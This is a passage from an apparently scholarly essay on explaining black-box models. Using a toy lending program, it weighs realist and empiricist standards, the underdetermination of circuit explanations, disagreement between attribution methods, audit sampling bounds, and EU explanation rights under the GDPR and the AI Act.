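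The two sides still disagree about interventions that nobody performs. There are about 412 million ways to insert one applicant's intermediate result into another's run of the lender's subtracting program, and none of these swaps happens in ordinary use. Van Fraassen's standard covers only actual phenomena. If nobody makes a swap, someone who claims that the program adds 40 to the debt will be right about every decision, and no swap result will contradict them. A realist can say that the claim is still false, which seems more sensible, since the order of the steps is written in the program whether or not anyone tests it.

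The choice of alignment map is harder to settle. Sutter and colleagues call the carrying variable spurious because it links directions that are "causally independent", but they use this notion informally and admit that it is hard to define for a deep network. Deleting the variable gave them good evidence in this case, but in others two maps might support different descriptions and both pass every deletion test that researchers try. A realist will think that at most one of the maps shows how the network encodes its variables, while an empiricist can choose the more convenient one.

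Claims about beliefs and goals leave the most room for disagreement. Chalmers connects the problem with radical interpretation, a philosophical programme that Donald Davidson named and set out in 1973. In a reply the next year, David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes and wants. Researchers can get close to that position with a network. Yet two of them could agree about every activation and intervention in a lender's model and still disagree about whether it aims to refuse a group of applicants or only predicts that others will refuse them.

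## When several explanations fit equally well

This kind of disagreement is an example of what philosophers call underdetermination, where the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. More evidence will often favor one explanation over the others, but in some cases no evidence could. For instance, physicists can write classical mechanics in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two forms predict the same results, even though on some readings they describe different basic entities.

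### Many rules for the same decisions

Rules A and B both match the lender's first four decisions, and so do many other rules. One family of rules has the form "approve if income exceeds t", with or without the condition "and debt is below d", where t and d are whole numbers. To match the four decisions, t must be between 40 and 59, and d, if the rule has one, must be at least 16. That leaves 1,720 rules, and no two of them agree about every possible applicant.

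Statisticians call a similar problem the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film, which shows one crime from four perspectives. *Can we Agree?* (2023) traces the term's use in machine learning to Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that models with nearly the same accuracy may rely on different features. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the usual definition. If L\* is the lowest error achieved on a dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model g with L(g) ≤ (1 + ε)L\*, for some small tolerance ε. On the four lending decisions, the lowest error is zero, so all 1,720 rules belong to the set.

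Breiman discussed many models of the same data, whereas the problem here is many explanations of the same model. Surrogates raise both problems, because an analyst fits a surrogate to a black box's outputs as one would fit any model to data. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that made identical predictions on 24 data sets. Feature attributions agreed well between models of the same kind, such as two tree-based models, but much less well between a tree-based model and a linear one. Each attribution may be right about its own model, but analysts who use a surrogate to infer a lender's reasons partly determine which reasons they find when they choose a tree instead of a linear formula.

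### When attribution methods disagree

Even for a single fixed model, different attribution methods often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusal. Nearly all the interviewees thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so Krishna and colleagues defined six measures of agreement that use only the order and signs of the scores.

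Suppose two methods explain why a lender rejected someone, and a plus sign means a feature counted towards rejection. From most to least important, the first method lists debt (+), income (+) and age (−). The second lists debt (−), age (−) and income (+).

| Measure | What it calculates | Result here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0.33 |
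| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.67 |

So the same two explanations can agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure.

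Krishna and colleagues then applied six attribution methods to models trained on four data sets. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news articles, signed rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP scores) had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

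In an online study, practitioners were shown pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, which is not underdetermination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about KernelSHAP and saliency, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. Suppose the lender's software approves applicants whose income minus debt exceeds 40, and an applicant earns 150 and owes 10. A small change in income would not affect the decision, so saliency gives income a score of zero. KernelSHAP compares the decision with the average decision and gives income about 0.35, if all possible applicants are equally common. Both scores are correct, so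 the paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and treat missing features alike before drawing any conclusion from a disagreement.

*GRANITE* (2026) addresses conflicts that remain because methods differ in how they divide the joint effect of several features and how they handle correlated features. It divides the possible inputs into regions where these choices matter little, so the methods agree within each region. However, an applicant near the edge of a region may also want to know the explanation for the neighboring one.

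### Counting the explanations of one small network

Looking inside a model should narrow the choice of explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested how much it does, using networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. They counted two explanations as incompatible only if both addressed the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but named different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

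The paper's main example is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. The paper searches it for explanations using the two strategies that interpretability researchers commonly follow.

Méloux and colleagues tested a strategy they call "where-then-what". A researcher first looks for a circuit, a subset of a network's units and connections that gives the right outputs when everything else is removed. The researcher then interprets the circuit by assigning each unit a logical step, such as "both inputs are 1", that fits its activations. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

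In the "what-then-where" strategy, researchers start from an algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its intermediate results. They test these places by swapping activations between runs, as in causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. Both passed the test perfectly, with a combined 159 possible locations in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

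These counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. For another XOR network of the same shape, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas, and four passed. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent and can use the same two units for their intermediate steps. A unit that computes "both" in one formula computes "not both" in the other, so the formulas differ only in which activations they label 1.

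Méloux and colleagues also list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in that network. In half of them, the first unit computes whether both inputs are 1 and the second computes whether neither is; in the other half, the roles are reversed. The published cut-off points show why. Each unit's activation has three levels, for no inputs, one input or both inputs being 1, but the researchers allowed only two-valued steps. Interpreters who agree on the levels must therefore still choose which neighbour to group the middle level with.

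### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob lent a book to", where the right answer is "Ann". They searched for a set of connections that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both were right every time. As the researchers collected 20 such sets, the number of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a set of just three connections, and could remove any one of them from the model and still find another good set.

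Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation, but their results don't establish this. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than choosing between the two names at random. Yet what remained included all but 96 of the second set's connections. Either those 96 matter a great deal, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is switched off. If the second explanation is right, the set shows what part of GPT-2 can do alone, which may differ from what that part does in the intact model. The result can also depend on how researchers switch parts off. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. It also reports that alternative groups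 of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reached a more reassuring result. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but each worked on the other words too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models to follow two different rules and confirmed that their tests could distinguish the rules.

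The two studies are compatible because they searched differently. Chen and colleagues forced their searches to diverge, while Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search to see what it usually found. A common core found by repeating a search may partly reflect the biases of the search method. It also may not be specific to the task, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for unrelated tasks consist largely of the same components. Differences between circuits can also reflect real differences in how the model works. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task.

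### Choosing the simplest explanation

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends doing the same for neural networks, partly because two research teams had published apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. It proposes a list of explanatory virtues, which are features that make an explanation more likely to be true. Besides accuracy and simplicity, the list includes success on new cases and being hard to vary, meaning that small changes would make the explanation worse.

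Rule A is easy to vary. It fits the first four decisions equally well with a threshold of 50 or 47, so those decisions do not determine the threshold. This is useful to know, but it does not help anyone choose between the two values.

Preferring the simpler explanation can also lead to choosing the wrong one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Rule A mentions only income, so by the first measure it is simpler than the true formula, which also mentions debt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that researchers have not yet agreed on a suitable measure for neural networks.

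Van Fraassen would object to the whole approach. He treats simplicity as a pragmatic virtue and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the idea that a simple world is more probable than a complicated one "surely absurd". The encyclopedia also describes a 2007 experiment by Tania Lombrozo in which people chose either one disease or a pair of diseases to explain a patient's symptoms. Most chose the pair only after learning that it was ten times as likely. People evidently like simple explanations for reasons other than their probability.

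That objection is weaker for a lender's software than for the universe, because programmers have reasons to write short rules, so a rule's brevity is some evidence that they wrote it. No programmer writes the rules a trained network follows, so anyone who uses simplicity as evidence about the network needs to show that training tends to produce simple computations.

Compact proofs, one of the methods Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour, tie simplicity more closely to truth. Researchers use an explanation to prove something about a model's performance, and prefer explanations that allow strong conclusions from short proofs. One could prove that the lender's software rejects everyone who earns 40 or less by running all 4,141 possible applicants with such incomes. The proof takes only one line if we know that the software subtracts debt from income, because debt is never negative and so the result cannot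 exceed 40. Rule A suggests the same conclusion but cannot prove it, because the software does not follow rule A. Nobody yet knows how to get useful proofs of this kind for large models.

Preferring simpler explanations cannot break some ties. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The four possible circuits contain neither unit, A alone, B alone, or both. With the other unit fixed at 0, either A or B alone gives the right output for every input. The circuit with both units also works but is larger, so a preference for small circuits leaves A and B tied. Swapping their names leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the units alike can choose between them.

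Choosing the simplest explanation does more harm here than leaving the tie unresolved, because it discards the circuit that includes both units. An engineer who believed A was the whole mechanism might remove A to disable the behaviour, and would find that nothing changed.

### Asking more of the model

Researchers can distinguish between the competing explanations by intervening on one unit at a time. If they set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

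*The Dead Salmons* states the general principle that asking more questions can rule out explanations but cannot make new ones fit. Let Z(Q) be the set of explanations that correctly answer every question in a set Q. If Q′ adds questions to Q, then Z(Q′) ⊆ Z(Q).

For the lender, two more test applications eliminate all 1,720 rules. The software rejects an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 25, which leaves only 200 rules that fit. It approves an applicant with an income of 90 and a debt of 30, which eliminates the rest. An analyst who then tries rules of the form "approve if income minus debt exceeds c" will find that c could be anything from 35 to 49. Two more applications, with differences of 40 and 41, determine c.

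Running more applications through the program will never show whether it subtracts debt or adds 40 to it, but swapping intermediate results between runs can. Even after tests of this kind, though, several explanations of the XOR networks remained. In the two-unit network, researchers knew which interventions to try because they could see both pathways. In a large network, a second pathway may be active only for certain inputs, and finding the right intervention then takes most of the effort. *The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, not just the one their method returned.

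### Agreement between independent methods

Another way to choose is to trust what several different methods agree on. Ian Hacking used an argument of this kind in 1985 to defend belief in things too small to see. In his example, a machine makes metal grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes, until they are invisible to the naked eye. Microscopes that work by a dozen unrelated physical processes all show that the tiniest grids have the same shape as the visible ones. Hacking thought it unreasonable to put this agreement down to "some gigantic coincidence".

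Van Fraassen made two replies. First, Hacking's claim that we know the grid's shape because we made it that way depends on the machine having succeeded, which is the point in dispute. Second, the argument from agreement depends on the premise that persistent similarities must have a true explanation, which a constructive empiricist does not accept.

The first reply does little to undermine tests of attribution methods, because an analyst who writes a program that ignores debt can confirm this by reading its code. The second is harder to dismiss, because attribution methods are much less independent than Hacking's microscopes. LIME and KernelSHAP both alter an input many times and fit a simple formula to the results, so they could easily share a mistake. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, certain pairs of gradient-based methods consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with the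 rest.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This training may make the model easier to explain, but the resulting agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct than agreement that arises without it.

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) set stricter conditions. Each method must first be robust on its own, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Different methods with the same goal must then agree about the same case, and must not agree when the cases differ. Requiring explanations to differ when cases differ excludes methods that give the same answer whatever the model does, such as the saliency methods whose maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights.

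Schuster and Boge accept that methods can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. Existing studies show that failing the conditions is a bad sign, but nobody has measured how often explanations that meet them are correct. The conditions also depend on how researchers decide that two models differ. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing outputs is usually enough. By that standard, the program that subtracts and the program that adds are the same model, so a method could be perfectly robust and never distinguish them.

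### A poor argument for constructive empiricism

All this might seem to favour people who judge explanations only by behaviour. The argument would run as follows:

1. Any account of a model's computation has rivals that fit the model's observable behaviour equally well.
2. Evidence that fits several rivals equally well gives no reason to believe one of them.
3. So nobody should believe any account of the computation.
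4. So people should believe only that an explanation fits the observable behaviour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia advises constructive empiricists not to argue this way. One reason comes from Rosen, who compares the belief that a theory fits all observable phenomena with the belief that it fits everything observed so far. Suppose rule A matches 10,000 recorded decisions. The record fits the claim that rule A will always match and the claim that it will fail tomorrow equally well. By the second step, nobody has a reason to believe that rule A will always match, but accepting rule A, in van Fraassen's sense, involves believing that it will. The argument therefore undermines the empiricist's belief as well as the realist's.

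The other reason is van Fraassen's permissive view of rationality. He thinks people may believe more than their evidence supports as long as they remain consistent and coherent, so he cannot accept a conclusion that forbids believing that a theory is true. In 2007 he agreed that the argument conflicts with his position.

His better argument is that believing a theory empirically adequate is less risky than believing it true, and people who take the smaller risk need not take the larger one. This entitles people to remain agnostic about how a model works, but it gives them no reason to criticise those who have examined its internals and formed a view.

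Méloux and colleagues also mention the option of accepting any explanation that helps people predict or control the model, rather than requiring a unique one. That is reasonable when the surviving explanations give the same advice. It doesn't work for an engineer who removes A and sees no change, because that engineer also needed to know about B.

### What realists can still claim

Realists can believe whatever all the surviving explanations have in common and need not choose among them. In the second XOR network, all four successful formulas compute whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. A realist can believe that the network computes both and remain undecided about the order of the later steps.

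This works only if the list of candidates is good enough, because an explanation that nobody thought of may disagree with all of them. All 1,720 rules that fit the first four decisions approve anyone who earns at least 60 and owes no more than 15. The software that subtracts debt does the same, although it is not among the 1,720. But if a lender's software rejected an applicant who earned 68 and owed 12, that decision would refute all 1,720 rules.

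Claims about what a network computes also seem safer than claims about which parts compute it. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found had different connections, but activations from runs with common words could replace those from runs with rare words. Chen and colleagues' results give realists a reason not to call any particular connection essential, but they do not show whether the different sets of connections carry out the same steps.

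Rejected explanations stay rejected, provided that the model has not changed and the test was sound. Of the 56 formulas for XOR, 52 failed, and no later experiment on that network will make them fit. The lender's software approved someone who earned 60 and owed 10, but rejected someone who earned 60 and owed 25. If income and debt are its only inputs and it does not decide at random, every explanation that fits must give debt some role. An explanation that mentions only income is therefore incomplete, whether the software subtracts or adds.

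## Documentation and outside audit

A test permanently rules out an explanation only if the test was sound and the model has not changed since. A loan applicant usually cannot confirm either condition, because the lender holds the software, the log of decisions and the surrogate. If the lender reports that rule A, "approve if income exceeds 50", matches all 10,000 entries in its log, the applicant has to trust that the report is accurate and the log is complete.

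### Why acceptance should depend on outside checks

One could object that documentation has no place in a standard for explanations, because auditability affects neither an explanation's fit nor its truth. A rule that matches everything the software does will still match after someone deletes the log, and a correct account of a network's computation stays correct if nobody writes it down.

An outside audit gives people more reason to accept the explanation. Müller and colleagues argue that since accepting a theory involves believing it is adequate, a SToBB has to provide grounds for that belief. The maintainer can get them by running the surrogate on the log, but the applicant has only a statement from the company that rejected them. If outsiders can check the statement and might have found it false, the applicant has better reason to believe it, even without checking it personally. A realist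 needs this at least as much as an empiricist, because claims about a computation are harder to check from outside.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose keeping outside checks but dropping post-hoc explanations. They want qualified experts to test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify its performance without making claims about how it works internally. Much like Rudin, they reason that a completely faithful surrogate would leave no black box to explain, so any surrogate for a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

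Certification might help a hospital choose a diagnostic model, but it would do less for a loan applicant. Software that predicts repayment very well can still reject someone because a clerk entered the wrong debt, and the applicant would have no reason to look for the error unless the lender's explanation mentioned debt. If nobody knows how faithful a surrogate is to the model it explains, auditing the surrogate is as reasonable as abandoning it.

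### What the record has to document

A SToBB should be documented well enough for a third party to audit, run and fully maintain it without help from its creators. Müller and colleagues offer a sheet of 25 questions as a starting point. The table groups the main topics and adds answers a lender might give for a very simple surrogate.

| Topic | What the documentation has to state | Possible answer |
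| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | What the record contains, how the maintainers obtain it and when they reject an entry | Income, debt and decision, copied from the software; rejected only if a figure is missing |
| Rule class | Which surrogates are allowed, how they process a case and which cases they do not cover | "Approve if income exceeds t", for any whole number t; covers everyone |
| Update policy | What triggers a revision and how it restores the fit | Any mismatch; the program looks for a t that fits every entry, and adds a limit on debt if there is none |
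| Diagnostics (optional) | Which statistics the maintainers track, and how often | Share of cases that forced a revision, every week |
| Control | Who may read or revise the record, and how they log revisions | Two named employees may revise it; each version has a number and a date |

Müller and colleagues also want people to be able to trace each part of the surrogate back to the observations behind it. An auditor could then check which entries determined rule A's threshold of 50. With only the first four decisions on record, the auditor would find that none of them did.

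The question sheet has gaps. According to the paper's main text, the documentation should specify who may perform updates and under what conditions, but the sheet covers only how maintainers perform and record them. It does not cover how many observations the maintainers rejected, although rejections can hide most of a surrogate's failures. It also omits the order in which the cases arrived. CoBoT's boxes depend on that order, so an auditor who doesn't know it cannot rebuild the surrogate and confirm that the maintainers followed their own procedure. The sheet also omits the random seeds behind any LIME scores, which an auditor would need for the same reason.

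Müller and colleagues compare their form of documentation to two that are already standard in machine learning, model cards and datasheets. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short reports on a trained model's intended uses and its performance, including for different groups of people. Datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed, describe what a data set contains and how and why its creators collected it. An auditor could use a datasheet to find out which past loans the lender's software learned from, and a model card to find its error rates for younger and older borrowers. Neither would normally contain rule A or any evidence that it matches the software.

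A SToBB is not evidence that the model is good, since its surrogate has to reproduce the model's mistakes too. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's refusals make financial sense should start with the model card. The SToBB is useful for checking whether the lender gives the right reasons for its refusals.

### What 300 fresh cases can show

An auditor who has the log and the surrogate can run the surrogate on every entry and check that it reproduces the logged decisions. If allowed to query the software, the auditor can also rerun some of the logged inputs to check that the software made those decisions. Neither check reveals much about whether the surrogate will match the software on the next applicant, because the maintainers built the surrogate to fit the logged entries.

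Fresh cases are more informative. The auditor freezes the explanation, draws n new cases at random from some population and compares the explanation's answers with the model's. If the explanation is wrong about a share p of the population, the chance that all n cases agree is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

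The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 300 cases all agree, the bound is about 1%. An explanation that was wrong for 1% of the population would pass this test only about one time in 20. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 agreeing cases. If one of the 300 cases disagrees, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

This lets an auditor draw conclusions about decisions that nobody has compared with the explanation. If the lender made 100,000 decisions last year and the auditor drew 300 of them at random, the bound covers the other 99,700 too. But van Fraassen's standard requires a disagreement rate of zero, which a sample cannot establish. Someone who accepts rule A after such a test has good evidence that it is nearly adequate, but would have to check all 100,000 decisions to know that it matched every one.

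The bound applies only to the population the auditor sampled. An explanation that is wrong about 1% of all applicants could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of them, such as recent immigrants or people with very large debts. An auditor worried about a group has to draw 300 cases from that group.

The auditor also has to sample the kind of claim the explanation will be used to make. Suppose again that the software subtracts debt from income and approves when the result exceeds 40. Among the 20,301 possible applicants, it rejects 5,096 who earn 50 or less. Rule A rejects all of them too, so 300 random cases from this group would all agree and the auditor could report a bound of 1%. But rule A also implies that each of these people would have got the loan with an income of 51. That is true only of the 506 who owe 10 or less, so as advice, rule A is wrong for 90% of the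 group. If the lender uses the rule to advise people, the auditor should draw rejected applicants at random, change their income according to the rule and run the altered applications. The same formula then applies, with p as the share of false advice.

A revised explanation needs to be tested on a new sample. If the auditor finds one disagreement in 300 cases and the maintainer repairs the surrogate to fit it, the repaired version agrees with all 300 only because the maintainer had seen the disagreement. The finished abalone surrogate agrees with all 4,177 observations for the same reason, so the 0.07% bound that the formula gives for 4,177 observations would not be valid.

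Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Suppose a maintainer submits 20 versions of a surrogate, each wrong on 1% of cases, and auditors test each version on 300 fresh cases. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 63%. Auditors should therefore publish the number of failed attempts with the result.

### Checking claims about the computation

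An auditor cannot tell from any sample of decisions whether the lender's program subtracts debt from income or adds 40 to the debt, but a handful of tests is enough if the auditor can swap intermediate results between runs. If the auditor draws two possible applicants at random and puts the second one's intermediate result into the first one's run, the two accounts predict different decisions about 45% of the time, so five random swaps would expose the wrong account about 95% of the time.

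The 3/n bound also applies to swaps. If 300 random swaps all turn out as an explanation predicts, the explanation probably fails on fewer than 1% of all such swaps. In a neural network, a flexible enough way of locating the intermediate result can make almost any explanation pass, so researchers should fix the location before the auditor draws the sample, just as they would freeze a surrogate.

| Claim | What an auditor needs to check it |
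| --- | --- |
| Rule A matches the log | The log and the rule |
| The log matches the software | Permission to rerun logged inputs |
| Rule A matches new decisions | A frozen rule and a random sample of new cases |
| An income of 51 would have been enough | Permission to run altered applications |
| The software subtracts debt from income | The ability to read and replace intermediate results |

Casper and colleagues made a general case for giving auditors deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Outside auditors of the most advanced AI systems had mostly been limited to sending queries and reading the outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that access to weights, activations and gradients would let auditors search for failures more effectively, interpret the model and retrain it to see what it can do. Code, training data and the developer's own test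 results would help auditors decide what to look for. Because companies worry about leaks, the paper also discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards. It recommends that auditors state what access they had, because readers cannot otherwise judge what it means when an audit finds no problems.

Their main concern was harmful behaviour that queries might miss. The argument is stronger for explanations of how a model computes, since the two lending programs show that queries sometimes cannot settle such claims even in principle. But it is weaker for most of what applicants ask, such as whether a smaller debt would have changed the decision, because a query answers that directly.

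The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 and strengthened the powers of some public authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can now order inspections of the companies it supervises, require correct and complete explanations during them, and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it also oversees AI systems in very large online platforms. National authorities would normally supervise a lender's in-house scoring model, but several member states had still not appointed theirs by the summer of 2026. The new powers do not give applicants or independent researchers any access of their own.

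### When the lender and the applicant want different things

A developer debugging a model wants an accurate explanation, but a lender facing a complaint may prefer a flattering one. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues argued that in most situations where the law calls for explanations, the giver and receiver have conflicting interests. Post-hoc methods leave many choices open and often disagree with each other, and there is usually no agreed correct explanation that the receiver could use to refute the one given. A model's owner can therefore arrange for a flattering explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods are unsuitable for the law's purposes, and that lawmakers should say more clearly what they want explanations to achieve, since other measures may achieve it better.

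The argument is strongest against attribution scores. If a lender tells an applicant that income contributed 0.35 to the decision, the applicant can hardly show that it was really 0.2, because the number depends on the method and the baseline. But a statement such as "you would have got the loan if you had owed 4" is true or false regardless of who chose it, and anyone who can query the software can check it. The lender can still choose which true statement to offer, and may prefer one that leaves out an embarrassing factor, so applicants are better protected if they can query the software themselves.

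Müller and colleagues separate the record from the explanations people draw from it, which could help here. They want the documentation to be good enough for third parties to write their own interfaces. A consumer group could then query the same record as the lender and publish different answers. But the lender would still have chosen the rule class and the extra measurements, and documenting those choices would not make them impartial. A regulator could reduce this problem by prescribing one method for all lenders in advance, so that none could choose a method after seeing its results on their own model. The prescribed method might not be the best for every model, but its results would at least be comparable.

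The owner also controls the log. Müller and colleagues leave open who may read or change a SToBB, how to protect its documentation from tampering and what privacy rules allow it to store. They accept that a SToBB cannot make up for missing access to the model's behaviour. If every surrogate has to fit the log, whoever decides what goes into it sets the standard for the surrogates.

Records held outside the lender would help an auditor detect altered or missing log entries. The lender could give each applicant a dated copy of the inputs and the decision, and on the same day send an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of the log entry, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the entry. Sending a fingerprint of the model file as well would let an auditor confirm that the model under audit is the one that made the decisions. By the same sampling bound as before, if an auditor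 collects the copies of 300 randomly chosen applicants and finds all of them in the log, the lender has probably left out fewer than 1% of its decisions. The auditor would need a list of applicants from some other source, though, because people who complain are not a random sample.

### What European law demands

The explanation in the Austrian credit case failed even the weakest standard, because it did not fit the one decision it was supposed to explain. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit agency told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. Yet the agency had in fact profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month for a phone contract.

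The Vienna court that heard the dispute appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency was also to provide a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test its account of the computation against a sample of outputs. The court pointed out that if customers could not verify what they were told, any company could supply incorrect information and the right would be worthless.

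The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. According to the court's press release, it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see.

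The words "actually applied" sound realist and, like the American rule about factors "actually considered or scored", exclude some explanations that an empiricist could accept. But the Court sees the right mainly as a way for people to express their point of view and contest the decision, which limits how much of the computation they need to know. For the applicant who earns 45 and owes 10, the lender could write: "We subtract your debt from your income and approve if the result is above 40. Yours was 35. You would have got the loan if you had owed 4." If the program actually adds 40 to the debt, this explanation gets the order of the steps wrong, but the applicant could contest the decision equally well with either version, so a court seems unlikely to object.

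So the law appears to require a true account of which data affected the result and how, at a level of detail the person can use. This is close to Sullivan's view that an explanation may simplify as long as it is right about whatever makes a difference for its purpose. An auditor could check most of this account by changing inputs and observing the decisions, without access to the model's internals.

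One purpose of the right of access is to let people check that a company processes their data lawfully, and querying the software cannot always establish this. Suppose a lender's software reads each applicant's religion but the value never changes a decision. No query would reveal this, and an explanation that left religion out would match the software's behaviour perfectly. The applicant may still have a legal complaint, but someone would have to look at the code to discover that the software reads religion.

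### The AI Act and its dates

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. It lets people whom a decision significantly affects obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

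In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR also applies to Article 86 because the wording and purpose are similar. BEUC wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act itself, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. Such explanations would cover matters well beyond the model, for which neither realists nor constructive empiricists offer a standard. A difference in wording also weakens the comparison with the GDPR. The GDPR entitles people to information about the "logic involved", whereas Article 86 mentions the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might therefore argue that it complies by saying that a low score from its software led a member of staff to refuse the loan.

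AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published a commentary arguing that Article 86 may add little in practice to the GDPR right. Article 86 should matter most where a person makes the final decision with the help of software, since the relevant GDPR provisions concern decisions based solely on automated processing.

It is also doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. Article 86 began to apply with most of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. For the list that includes credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would keep a lender's existing model outside Article 86 until the lender significantly changes its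 design. How long the exemption lasts could therefore depend on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. Until these points are settled, a rejected applicant has to rely on the GDPR.

The Act's documentation duties start on the same date in December 2027. Providers of high-risk systems will have to prepare technical documentation that includes the system's general logic and main design choices, and the systems will have to log events automatically. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover will be able to use a simplified form. Most of this resembles a model card and a datasheet more than a SToBB. The logs could supply the observations for a surrogate, but the Act does not require anyone to build one or to measure how often an explanation agrees with the system. Applicants also cannot demand to see the technical documentation.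 National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request it through the market surveillance authority, so an applicant who suspects that an explanation is false would have to persuade one of these bodies to investigate.
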